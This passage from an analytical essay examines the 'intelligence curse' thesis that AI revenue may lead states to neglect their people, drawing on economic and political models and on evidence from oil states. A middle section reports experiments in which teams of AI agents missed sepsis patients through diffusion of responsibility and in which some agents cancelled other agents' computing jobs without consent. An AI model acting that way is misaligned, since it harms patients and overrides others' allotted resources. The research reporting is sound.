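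Drago and Laine accept that parents will want human teachers, but reply that governments will have no incentive to fund schools. This answers the objection only for parents without savings, dividends or votes, because other parents could pay a teacher themselves or demand that the state do it.

On the Limitless Podcast they made a better point about where the parents' money comes from. People can earn a living by teaching, entertaining and caring for one another, but they also have to buy food and energy, which AI-run companies would supply. Suppose people spend 30% of their income on such goods and 70% on one another's services. If none of the money paid to the companies returns to people, each round of spending is 70% as large as the one before, and after five rounds about 17% of the original amount is left.

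Now suppose that the owners of AI companies and the state together put $30 billion a year back into this human economy, by hiring nannies and musicians or by paying benefits. Human incomes would settle at $100 billion, because the 30% that leaks out would then equal the amount coming in. If the owners and the state halved their spending, human incomes would eventually halve too. A preference for human work can therefore keep many people employed, but their income would depend on what a much smaller group chose to spend. Families that owned shares in the AI companies would be in a far stronger position, since part of the leak would come back to them.

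In the same interview, the authors considered a country where wages stay near today's level and nearly everyone has a sociable job. They still worried, because its government would mostly care about energy, chips and military strength, and AI would handle all of these. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

### Whether companies would run out of customers

Another common objection is that companies would ruin themselves by replacing their workers, because nobody could afford their products. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* says they constantly encounter versions of this objection and considers it a misconception.

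The commenter is mostly right. A carmaker can't get richer by giving people money to buy its cars, because it only gets its own money back and loses the cars. An economy needs buyers, but there don't have to be many of them, and they don't have to be ordinary people. Drago and Laine expect production to follow the goals of whoever holds the money, which might be more weapons for a government or a colony on Mars for a billionaire. Café chains would close while landlords and energy companies did better than ever. In the extreme case, much of the economy could run without human customers.

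The objection does point to some powerful allies. Supermarkets, phone makers and advertisers need millions of people with money to spend. None of them would gain by paying those people itself, but all would gain if the state taxed somebody else to do it, so they would have a commercial reason to lobby for a basic income (a regular payment to everyone, with or without a job). They would be most useful early on, because once their customers had become poor, they would have little money left for lobbying.

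### From a missing incentive to actual neglect

Even a state with nothing to gain from its people might look after them. Rich democracies pay for the lifelong care of people with severe disabilities, most of whom will never pay that much in tax. Many countries also punish cruelty to animals, which have no money, votes or weapons. This concern for the powerless is real, but it tends to give way when it becomes expensive, as it has with factory farming, which the same countries allow.

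Drago and Laine admit that an incentive does not guarantee an outcome, and that cultures and institutions have a lot of inertia. They give three reasons why states have come to care more about people over the past few centuries: the Enlightenment brought moral and political change, wealth and technology let societies help their poor on a scale that most earlier ones could not afford, and educated, prosperous citizens made states stronger. They expect AI to remove the third reason, affect moral ideas in complicated ways and increase wealth enormously, so their own account implies that the second reason would become much stronger.

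If a country spends 20% of its national income on looking after its people and then becomes ten times richer, it could provide the same care for 2% of its income, which even a mildly sympathetic government might pay. The saving would be smaller if AI companies had bid up the price of land and energy.

Drago and Laine's reply is about timing. They think the growth needed to pay for a generous basic income will arrive only with general-purpose robots, which they expect some time after AI has taken over office work. Millions of office workers could go several years without their incomes before the state could afford to replace that money. But the state would still need human soldiers during those years, so people would keep some leverage.

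They also cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, for the claim that only total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics have ever reduced inequality by much. That claim supports their prediction of a frozen class system better than their prediction of poverty, because a government could keep everybody fed and housed without making the rich noticeably less rich.

The argument that a missing incentive leads to actual neglect also requires that rulers' other reasons for looking after people give way once people stop being useful. This could happen because votes, laws and moral feeling turn out to depend on people's usefulness, or because rulers who keep caring lose out to rulers who don't.

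Votes and laws are the clearest example of this dependence, because they need officials and soldiers to enforce them. If AI does that work, votes and laws count only if the AI follows the law even when the head of government tells it not to. Different governments and companies could make different choices about whether to build it that way. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that institutional solutions alone won't be stable, partly because the curse may take hold while people are still working on them. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes that juries of citizens chosen by lot should oversee advanced AI, but those juries would also need someone to carry out their decisions.

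Moral feeling doesn't depend on usefulness in the same way. People gave to beggars long before any state wanted an educated workforce. Here the argument has to rely on competition, as Drago and Laine do, and it doesn't require any ruler to be cynical. On the Limitless Podcast, they imagined a kind ruler in 1500 who spends his money on free health care and is then invaded by a neighbour who spent his on soldiers. Liberals in 1800 were luckier, because freedom and education happened to make countries strong.

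*The Intelligence Curse* takes its model of this process from MacInnes and colleagues, who compare possible societies by how well people live in them and how well they compete. Societies that fall below a certain level of competitiveness don't survive. A new technology might make possible both a better society than any before it and a harsher one that competes even better. The level needed to survive then rises, and the best society that can reach it may be worse than the one people started with. One of their examples is bronze, which was so scarce that a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large infantry armies, and power became less centralised.

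A commenter on LessWrong objected that Drago and Laine put too much weight on weak, slow economic effects, and argued that people were more likely to lose control through AI-enabled coups, propaganda or lobbying. Drago and Laine conceded that selection is often slow, but argued that it speeds up when technology changes quickly and that its effects can appear suddenly in a crisis, as when the world wars forced states to reorganise. Leaders who can see what is coming may also change course before any rival defeats them.

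Foresight can also weaken their case, because a government that sees a ruinous race ahead can negotiate limits or write protections for its citizens into law while they still have leverage. Drago and Laine accept that enough coordination would prevent the problem, but doubt that it will come in time. In the same reply, they said that AI-enabled coups and lobbying become easier once people have lost their economic role, and they called AI propaganda a different threat that their series addresses only in passing. The commenter answered that fast change, crises and better planning strengthen coups, propaganda and lobbying at least as much. The link between economic irrelevance and coups is plausible, but anyone trying to prevent a coup would still need to know who might attempt one.

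A state that supports its citizens also loses ground to rivals only in proportion to what that support costs. Drago and Laine warn that a country which taxes AI companies to fund a basic income could fall behind. The warning is serious if the payments take 20% of national income, but at 2%, a rival that invested the money instead would pull ahead only slowly. In his early essay, Drago expected the outcome to be locked in within one to five years of labour-replacing AI becoming widely available. Outside wartime, competition has rarely changed how states behave that quickly.

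Drago and Laine expect several powers to remain. They consider a single winner extremely dangerous, because nobody could remove a winner who turned out to be corrupt. But even with several powers, some rich and secure states could look after their people for generations while others neglected theirs, depending on their voters, laws and who happened to be in charge.

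## What formal models and simulations add

Drago and Laine's argument has an economic half, in which AI comes to earn most of the income, and a political half, in which rulers then stop spending on people. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of both, and most of the political ones are older than the worry about AI. A model can show which assumptions each conclusion requires, some of which are easy to miss in the verbal arguments, but it can't show that either outcome will happen.

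### Wages when computers can do any job

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models what would happen to pay if enough computing power could do any job, including physical and social ones, and the supply of computing power grew without limit. Restrepo calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and suggests food, energy and policing as examples. Hospitality and the arts are probably "supplementary", because an economy could keep growing with the same number of novelists.

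In his model, AI ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Comparative advantage doesn't leave any kind of bottleneck work to people alone. If only people grew food, the supply of farm labour would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and food would eventually become so expensive that it paid to move computers into farming. Some supplementary jobs may stay entirely human, but only because people do them too cheaply for automation to be worthwhile.

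From then on, nobody can earn more than the cost of the computing power that would replace them. If $40,000 of computing a year can do a nurse's job, a hospital won't pay a nurse $50,000. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, the economy's output is

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace every worker, and A is what one unit of computing power produces. Workers' share of income is H/(Q + H). When Q equals H, they get half. When Q has grown to 99 times H, they get 1%. Their total pay is A × H in both cases, so they are no poorer than before, although almost all the new income has gone to the owners of computers.

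Replacing human workers with AI could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. At the lower figure, eight billion brains have 80,000 times the capacity of the computers. If replacing a worker took as much computing as a brain does, and computing capacity doubled every year, the computers would need about 16 years to match the brains. But AI may need far less computing than that for most jobs, so this calculation can't reliably predict the date.

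Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. They could set up a zone without AI and work there as they do now, so a competitive economy would have to pay them at least what they would produce there. This contradicts Drago and Laine's prediction that most people will be unable to support themselves. However, the argument holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in the AI-free zone would also need land and energy, and AI companies could outbid them. Restrepo replies that AI would help to expand the supply of both, and that the total of wages and income from things like land would still rise, but people who own no land could still be worse off.

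The result also concerns total pay, so some workers could still do much worse than others. If the pace depends on discoveries in AI rather than the supply of computing power, a profession's pay can drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that only its members could do.

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, base their model on the fact that people build AI. In the model, wages fall for workers whom AI can replace, such as routine coders. Wages rise in line with GDP for doctors and teachers, whom AI helps but can't replace, and faster than GDP for the engineers who build AI. A monopoly in AI slows these changes because the monopolist charges more and sells less. Replaceable workers then lose less, but the economy is smaller.

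Labour's share can't collapse in the competitive version of this model, because people make the AI without any capital and all income goes to workers of one kind or another. The two models therefore differ mostly in whether AI can build AI. If AI can't do that yet, a government still depends on taxing people's work, but increasingly on a fairly small group of engineers. Those engineers would have a lot of bargaining power, and they might not use it to help anyone else.

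### A ruler's choice about schools

For example, a ruler who cares only about money and staying in office might consider spending 100 on schools. The schools would raise people's incomes by 500 in total, and a 30% tax would give the ruler 150 of that. They would also lower the ruler's risk of losing office by one percentage point, which is worth 20 if the ruler values office at 2,000. The schools are worth 170 to the ruler and cost 100, so the ruler pays for them.

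Now suppose that AI does most of the work and the same schools raise incomes by only 50. The ruler gets 15 in tax and the same 20 in protection. That total of 35 is less than the 100 the schools cost, so the ruler stops funding them.

Voters could change the answer. If they care enough about schools that funding them lowers the ruler's risk of losing office by five percentage points, that protection is worth 100 to the ruler. With the 15 in tax, the schools are worth 115, so the ruler keeps paying for them even though they lose money.

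The numbers are invented, but they help to show which assumptions matter. The most important is the fall from 500 to 50, which doesn't follow from a fall in labour's share of income. A ruler who collected a thousand times more from AI than from workers would still gain by spending 100 to get 150. Schools stop paying for themselves only if education stops raising what people earn. On Restrepo's account, a graduate would earn more than a school-leaver only if replacing her took more computing power, which may not be true of an accountant compared with a plumber.

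AI tutors might also make schools cheaper. If they cut the cost from 100 to 30, even the ruler without voters would keep the schools open. But a ruler who can't borrow has to compare schools with whatever else the money could buy, and a data centre might return far more.

AI revenue also makes office worth more, which gives a ruler who fears losing it more reason to please people. If office is worth more than 8,500, one point of protection is worth enough for the ruler to keep the schools even without voters. But if surveillance drones provide the same protection for 10, a sensible ruler would not spend more than 10 on schools to get it.

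### Whom a ruler has to please

How much providing schools helps a ruler stay in power depends largely on how many people's support the ruler needs. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) calls these people the winning coalition. In a military dictatorship it might be a few dozen officers, and in a democracy it is a large part of the electorate. Leaders can reward their coalition with private goods, such as cash, or with public goods that everyone enjoys, such as clean water and schools. Giving 50 generals $1 million each costs $50 million, while giving 5 million voters the same would cost $5 trillion. A leader who needs 5 million supporters therefore offers them public goods.

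The leader's revenue in their model is

R + N × r × f(g)

where R is income that requires no work from citizens, such as oil money or foreign aid. The rest is tax at rate r on N residents, each of whom produces f(g), which rises with the supply of public goods g. Income from AI would belong in R. If AI also meant that healthier and better-educated people no longer produced more, public goods would stop paying back any of their cost. This is the economic half of the intelligence curse in a single line.

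In this model, the political effects of AI revenue depend on the size of the leader's coalition. A leader with a large coalition would still buy public goods at full price, because paying so many supporters privately costs even more. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that large-coalition leaders spend much of their unearned income on public goods, while small-coalition leaders keep a large part of it and spend most of the rest on their supporters. So the same AI revenue could pay for better hospitals in Denmark and more palaces in North Korea. The model is as structural as anything in Poulantzas, but Miliband's complaint about treating unlike states as the same case doesn't apply to it, because it distinguishes states by coalition size.

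In the model, a free press and freedom of assembly make people more productive but also help them organise against the government. A leader who fears a revolution can either restrict these freedoms or offer people enough to keep them content. In the numerical example, leaders who need between 39 and 662 supporters face a credible threat. Of these, leaders who need fewer than about 494 respond with restrictions, and the rest provide more public goods. Unearned income makes restrictions more likely, and the article's regressions on oil and aid are mostly consistent with this.

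AI might matter most by changing the size of the coalition. Leaders in the model always want a smaller one, but its members usually resist because none of them can be sure of surviving a purge. The article describes how Saddam Hussein overcame this resistance in July 1979, days after he became president of Iraq. He called the leading figures in the government to a meeting and named 68 of them, one at a time, as members of a plot he had probably made up. Armed guards escorted out those who would not go. The rest cheered once they realised they were safe. Even Saddam still needed the people who cheered, but if AI could do their work, they could do less to stop the next purge.

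Rulers have sometimes enlarged the coalition instead. In 2006, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offered an explanation based on the threat of revolution. The rich could promise to share their wealth, but the poor know the threat will pass and the rich can then break their word. Economists call this a commitment problem. Giving the poor the vote helps solve it, because they can then set taxes themselves after the threat has passed.

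If this is right, a promise to pay everyone a basic income once AI has taken their jobs is worth little on its own. People would need a guarantee they could enforce, and they would have to get it while they could still strike or revolt. Even the right to vote would help only while it was difficult to take away. A security force that permanently ended the threat of revolution would also remove this reason for extending the vote again.

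Bueno de Mesquita and Smith object that this account doesn't allow the rich to buy off some of the poor, and that it treats revolution as an outside shock rather than a choice revolutionaries make. A 2004 model by Acemoglu, Robinson and Thierry Verdier does include buying people off. In it, a kleptocrat (a ruler who steals from the country) faces two groups of producers who could remove him if they acted together. If one group proposes this, the ruler offers the other a bribe, funded partly by taxing the first group heavily. Each group expects the other to take the bribe, so neither proposes removing him, and the ruler may never have to pay it.

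In this model, oil money and foreign aid make a ruler safer because they make his offer of a bribe more believable, and AI revenue would do the same. Productive groups cost more to buy off, so people whose work AI had made worthless might be cheap to bribe. The ruler must be able to tax one group at will, which courts and legislatures in many countries would prevent, but he doesn't need drones or even a loyal army.

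### Taxing the owners of AI

A government that wants to look after its citizens might be unable to if it depends for revenue on AI companies that won't invest when it taxes them. This is a modern version of the claim that the state in a capitalist country must serve the owners of capital. Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) tested the logic of that claim with a formal model in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* and concluded that it is false in a static sense. In their model, with suitable taxes and transfers, almost any division of consumption between workers and owners is compatible with continued private investment.

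A tax on payouts to a company's owners can leave their return on reinvested profits unchanged. Suppose a government takes 50% of whatever an AI company pays its owners but doesn't tax the profits it reinvests. If the company reinvests $40 million, the owners give up $20 million after tax. If the investment grows by 10% to $44 million and the company then pays it out, they receive $22 million after tax, which is the same 10% return they would have earned without the tax.

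The same calculation shows when owners can constrain the government. If they learn that the tax will rise to 75% next year, they can expect only $11 million in return for the $20 million they give up now. They will take the money out while they can, and investment will fall until the new rate takes effect. A government expected to raise taxes may therefore lose investment before it collects any extra revenue.

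The calculation leaves out owners who move their data centres abroad or use their profits to defeat the tax in parliament. *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations* (Swank, 1992) found that low business investment was associated with cuts in corporate taxes in 16 rich democracies between 1965 and 1984, but the effect was small. It seems that owners can pressure governments to some extent, but that the need for investment doesn't by itself force a government to neglect its people.

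### Elites who can change what voters want

The voters who saved the schools in the illustration had fixed opinions. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that needs a majority for its policies but can pay to change people's minds, at a cost that rises steeply with the number of minds it changes. The elite also doesn't know which of two policies it will want next year.

In Kunievsky's model, a single elite that changes public opinion always moves it towards an even split, and does so faster as persuasion gets easier. An even split leaves the elite with fewer people to win over if it later changes its mind. For example, if the elite turns against a trade agreement that 80% of voters support, it has to win over 30% of the public, compared with hardly anyone if opinion were evenly split. Even a well-meaning elite would move opinion towards an even split if it expected to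 change its mind.

When two opposed elites take turns in power, an evenly split public is just as easy for the rival to win over. Each may instead prefer to build a majority so large that the other won't find it worthwhile to reverse.

Whether a majority is safe from a rival elite depends on the cost of persuasion. For example, if getting its way is worth 1 to each elite and moving a share x of the public costs 25x², the rival would pay to move at most 20% of the public, so a majority of 70% is safe. If the cost falls below 4x², the rival would pay to move half the public, and even unanimous support wouldn't be safe. Kunievsky's simulations over a longer period also end in an even split when persuasion is cheap. Competition between elites therefore protects public agreement least when persuasion is cheapest, and AI is expected to make it cheaper.

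In the schools example, the ruler could also substitute persuasion for spending on people. If a campaign costing 20 could convince voters that schools don't matter, the five points of protection would shrink, and the ruler could close the schools while still holding elections. But the model assumes that persuasion works and that people out of power can do little to counter it, and voters whose children's school has just closed may be harder to convince.

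### Harm without a culprit among AI agents

In each of these political models, somebody makes a decision, even if anyone else in the same position would make the same one. Kulveit and colleagues also claim that institutions can fail people without anyone deciding that they should. Researchers have produced something like this on a small scale with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

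Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked a single agent and a team of nine agents running on the same model, one as manager and eight as coders, to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients, which would bring the average to at least $1,445, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money.

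The teams' programs generally missed more sepsis patients than the single agents' programs did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the study's five models from the AI company Anthropic, teams caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and only about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, about 3 points. An operator therefore can't tell from one task how a team will do on another.

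Coders in the teams tended to keep to their own part of the program. Teams tested the whole program less often than single agents did, and when they noticed that it would harm patients, they were less likely to try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, though the link was much weaker for the news articles. Srinivasan and colleagues call this pattern diffusion of responsibility. Reviewers and group chats didn't reliably help. Putting one agent in charge of the safety of the whole system and having the manager write a safety document for everyone helped most.

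All nine agents in those teams worked for the same client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each agent a different person to serve, which is a little more like an economy. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, it compared these teams with a single agent that served everybody.

In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result with Claude Opus 5 and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5. Separate agents that could message one another achieved 30% with Opus 5 and 12% with Sonnet 5. Many of these agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

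In another setting, agents placed a group order or made a group booking, and one person had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that completed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but it had the message in its context when it ordered in only 47% to 67% of cases. When the researchers blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 73% of the runs they had previously failed, compared with 46% when the researchers simply repeated those runs.

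In the computing experiment, agents based on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen cancelled or shrank other agents' jobs without consent roughly four to seven times per run. Groups of agents usually scored higher in runs with this kind of interference than in runs without it.

The clearest case of harm without a culprit comes from a simulated road network. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 GPT agents chose between routes. When a one-sentence warning was added that others might follow the same routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not all get stuck on one road.

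Any driver on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. This result is quite different from gradual disempowerment because the drivers were hurting themselves by mistake, and people usually have good reason to correct such mistakes, whereas the careful insurer in the earlier example lost customers by being careful.

All three experiments test coordination. None tests whether institutions neglect people they no longer need, because nobody in them stops being useful and no agent's income depends on whether the others are healthy or educated. The runs in *Worse Together* cover periods such as one night or one morning, with no elections, lawsuits or bankruptcies, so they leave out both competition driving out careful actors and voters removing careless ones. The agents also come from a handful of models and tend to make the same mistakes together, whereas people differ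 more. This difference would shrink if agents from a few companies took over much of the work in real institutions.

The remedies don't carry over easily either. A researcher can put one agent in charge or add a paragraph to every agent's instructions, but nobody can do either to competing governments. The single agent that did well in *Worse Together* also had instructions to serve every user. Copying that arrangement in a real country would mean giving one person or body control of everything and hoping it served everyone, which is the outcome people who worry about power concentration want to avoid.

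A more relevant experiment would put one agent in charge of a budget and let it decide how much to spend on the others. In some runs its income would depend on their work, and in others the income would arrive automatically. If the agent spent much less on the others when it didn't need them, that would be some evidence about how AI systems might govern. It would be weaker evidence about human rulers, because they also have families, consciences and enemies to consider.

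## Evidence from oil states, taxation, conscription and schooling

Many rulers of oil states have already been in a position like that, because oil money reaches a government whether or not its citizens are healthy, educated or employed. If states look after people because they need them, states with a lot of oil should look after them worse. Drago and Laine's comparison between AI and oil depends on this prediction. Researchers have tested the idea for more than twenty years, though most measured democracy rather than schools or clinics.

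### Oil and democracy

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured its oil dependence by fuel exports as a share of GDP. He controlled for average income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and the state's democracy score five years earlier. He estimated that fuel exports of about 45% of GDP, the level in Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait, lowered a state's score by about 1.5 points.

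Poor countries lost the most. A country of 20 million people that began exporting $10 billion of oil a year would lose 0.93 points if its average income was $800, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000. Exports of food and other crops did not have this effect. That would fit the idea that oil does harm because its revenue goes directly to rulers, since farming employs far more people than drilling and most of its proceeds go to private sellers.

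Ross noted in a footnote to the article that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself at other times. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used comparisons of this kind, with data going back to 1800, to argue against the resource curse. They followed 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. Democracy tended to fall as resource income rose in only eight of them. The two rose together in 19, and there was no clear pattern in the other 26.

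Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and objected that Haber and Menaldo had not compared these 53 countries with anything. A monarchy might, for example, score 10 out of 100 for democracy in both 1975 and 2005, while its oil income rises and falls. Its own record would show no effect of oil. But if similar countries without oil went from 10 to 60 over the same years, oil may have kept the monarchy's score 50 points lower. The actual gap was smaller. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratised further and faster.

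Haber and Menaldo also compared oil states with others, using regressions on 163 countries, and still found no resource curse. Andersen and Ross object to the period these regressions cover. No country produced as much as $100 of oil per person in a year until 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies took most of the profits until governments nationalised the industry, mainly in the 1970s. By one estimate, the governments' share rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

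Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democracies at more than twice the rate of countries with it.

The size of the effect is much less certain. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, an extra $2,600 of oil income per person lowers the democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if oil's effect changed in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it changed in 1984. They estimate that oil explains about 3% of the variation over time in oil producers' scores after 1984, or 4.5% if it affects only the authoritarian ones. These figures exclude lasting differences between countries, such as Saudi Arabia and Norway, so they probably understate oil's effect, but they still leave much of the variation to other causes.

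If Andersen and Ross are right about nationalisation, it matters who receives the money. Oil had little visible effect on democracy while foreign companies kept most of the profits, though there was also much less oil then. Drago and Laine expect AI companies to collect the rent and governments to depend on taxing them. The evidence from after 1980 is therefore relevant only to governments that manage to collect those taxes.

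### Revenue without taxpayers

Most theories about oil and democracy are really about where governments get their money, but good data on this were scarce for a long time. *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* (Prichard, Salardi and Segal, 2014) compared 159 countries between 1990 and 2010, using a new dataset that separates ordinary taxes from oil and other resource revenue. Eighteen of the countries collected at least 13% of GDP from sources other than ordinary taxes. Even by a lenient definition, only two of these, Botswana and Timor-Leste, were democracies on average, compared with half of all developing countries.

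Their statistical results depend on the method. When they compared all countries together, states that relied more on ordinary taxes were more democratic. When they compared each country only with itself over time, the relationship nearly vanished. It reappeared when they used a method that combines both kinds of information, and when they estimated the relationship separately for each country and averaged the results. But that last method can't establish whether taxes promote democracy or democracy promotes taxes, and they found signs of both.

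Comparisons between countries can overstate oil's effect, while comparisons within countries can miss it. Ten of the fifteen states most dependent on oil in Ross's list are in the Middle East, so a comparison between countries may attribute to oil the effects of something else they share, such as their colonial history or their neighbours. A comparison within countries avoids this by using only what changes in each country over time. But if oil keeps dictators in power, its effect is a lack of change, which this method leaves out. In one of Prichard and colleagues' tests, the strict within-country version had to drop every state that did not switch between democracy and autocracy during the period. That left 29 countries and excluded almost all the major oil producers.

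The estimated damage is large. Ordinary taxes provided 91% of government revenue in Senegal and 22% in Nigeria. Moving from Senegal's level to Nigeria's lowers the predicted democracy score by 11 points out of 100 in the short run. The model carries about 87% of each year's score over to the next, so the loss accumulates, eventually to about 82 points. That total depends heavily on the carryover percentage. At 80%, it would be about 55 points. Either way, the prediction extends far beyond the 21 years of data.

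The evidence that taxation itself helps democracy is weaker. Income from oil and similar sources was fairly consistently bad for democracy, but increases in ordinary taxes helped it in some tests, made no difference in others, and harmed it in at least two. This weakens the case for protecting people simply by keeping them on the tax rolls. The version published four years later, *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy* (2018), describes the harm from resource revenue as long-term and finds that short swings in income matter little. If AI revenue worked in the same way, a government might live on it for years before anyone could detect a political effect.

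### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Drago and Laine mainly predict that rulers will stop spending on people. Evidence about health and education tests this more directly than democracy scores do, because a government that refuses to hold elections can still build hospitals.

*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) begins with Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, when Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman and Teodoro Obiang in Equatorial Guinea. Both men ruled for decades without facing a competitive election. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, far below the Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109 over the same period, still above the sub-Saharan African average of 89.

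Child mortality normally counts deaths before the age of five, and infant mortality only those before the age of one. This difference can't explain the gap, because a country's infant mortality is never higher than its child mortality. Timing is a more serious problem, because Oman began exporting oil in the 1960s but Equatorial Guinea did so on a large scale only in the mid-1990s. For most of the period, Obiang did not have the money that Qaboos had. Even so, after about fifteen years of oil wealth, Equatorial Guinea still did worse than a region that was mostly much poorer.

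Oil money alone did not lead Oman to spend on public services either. Qaboos's father, Sultan Said, had oil money from the mid-1960s but spent little of it on his people. His 1968 budget gave 75% to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He thought schools produced rebels, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

By then Sultan Said was already fighting a rebellion. It had begun in 1965 in the southern region of Dhofar, and in 1968 its leaders became openly Marxist and set out to take over the whole country. A second group began attacking towns in the north. In July 1970 Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British help, because Qaboos and the British believed that only development could prevent a revolution. The number of schoolchildren rose from 750 in June to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools from 3 in 1970 to 68 in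 1973. Qaboos had enough oil money to keep increasing military spending as well.

Eibl and Hertog conclude that oil-rich rulers spend on welfare when an organised mass movement threatens to replace the government. A separatist movement doesn't have this effect, because better clinics in the capital won't satisfy people who want their own state. Rulers without oil may face the same threat, but they often have to choose between paying for soldiers and paying for schools.

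To test this worldwide, they compared each country that faced such a threat with a weighted mix of countries that did not, chosen to match its earlier record. In oil-rich states, access to health care and education was more equal in the 15 years after a threat to the central government, and secondary-school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher than in the comparison group. There was no consistent improvement in oil-poor states or after separatist revolts.

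The effect seems to come from left-wing movements, which usually demand redistribution. Religious and right-wing movements did not clearly produce it, though there were few of them to study. Eibl and Hertog also did not test whether oil-rich rulers who face no threat spend less on their people than rulers without oil. Most earlier studies found that they do. But many of those studies compared oil states with other countries of the same average income, which makes the oil states look worse than they should. A country that oil has recently made as rich as Denmark has not had a century to build schools, as Denmark has. A few studies that avoid this comparison find that resource wealth improves health and education.

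This evidence supports half of the intelligence curse argument. Sultan Said behaved much as Drago and Laine would predict. Oil money let him ignore his people, but it also made it cheap for his son to look after them once he had a reason to, and revenue from AI could do the same.

Drago and Laine doubt that an autocrat in the age of AI would follow Oman's example. They argue that a ruler who gives in to a threat can always return to repression later. Oman's rulers did not return to it, even though the left-wing movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s. They kept paying for public services for decades, perhaps because withdrawing them would have given people a new reason to rebel. Drago and Laine also argue that AI surveillance and drones would prevent the threat from arising at all, and nothing in the evidence from oil states contradicts that.

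### Countries that were democratic before the money came

Norwegians have benefited from their country's oil without needing to rebel. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests the country's oil income, is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and few countries have higher living standards. Steinar Holden, an economist who advised the Norwegian finance ministry, points out that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, long before it found oil. It also had honest officials, working courts and a press that scrutinized both.

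Botswana is another such case. It depended more heavily on mineral exports than any other country in Ross's list for 1995, and it has held regular elections since independence in 1966. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those which were already fairly democratic did not. Caselli and Tesei (2011), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, similarly found that sudden gains in resource income tended to make autocracies more autocratic but had no effect on the political system of democracies.

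This is encouraging for rich democracies, which may be among the first states to rely on AI revenue. But only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue comes from oil, compared with about 75% in Saudi Arabia. Norwegians still pay for most of their government and do most of the country's work. Their institutions have held up under fairly mild dependence on oil, but nobody knows how well they would hold up if oil supplied 90% of the state's revenue.

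### Wars, taxes and soldiers

Tilly used European history to argue that states serve people because they need them. Kings who fought wars needed more money than their own lands brought in, so they had to bargain with the people who had it. In England, this bargaining helped Parliament gain control over taxes.

Rulers could also meet this need in much worse ways. Russia's rulers got money and men for their wars by tying peasants to the land and forcing nobles to serve. Tilly stressed this difference, and argued that bargaining was more likely where there was a lot of mobile wealth, because merchants could hide their money or leave, and peasants mostly could not.

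Rulers who had easier ways to raise money than taxing their subjects often did not bargain with them. The sociologist Miguel Centeno (1997) showed that Latin American governments in the nineteenth century usually paid for wars by borrowing or by selling a commodity. Peru sold guano (seabird droppings) to European farmers as fertiliser, and in 1855 it abolished the head tax on its Indigenous people. Chile took nitrate fields from its neighbours, and by 1900 nitrates and iodine provided half of its revenue. Neither state had to build the kind of tax system that had forced European rulers to bargain with their subjects.

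Ross cites research by Jill Crystal, who found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to merchants. He also cites Laurie Brand's study of Jordan, where demands for representation grew when foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad fell in the 1980s. But he quotes an objection from John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had ever led people to demand a say in how governments spent them. Heavy taxes caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but the rebels did not ask for democracy.

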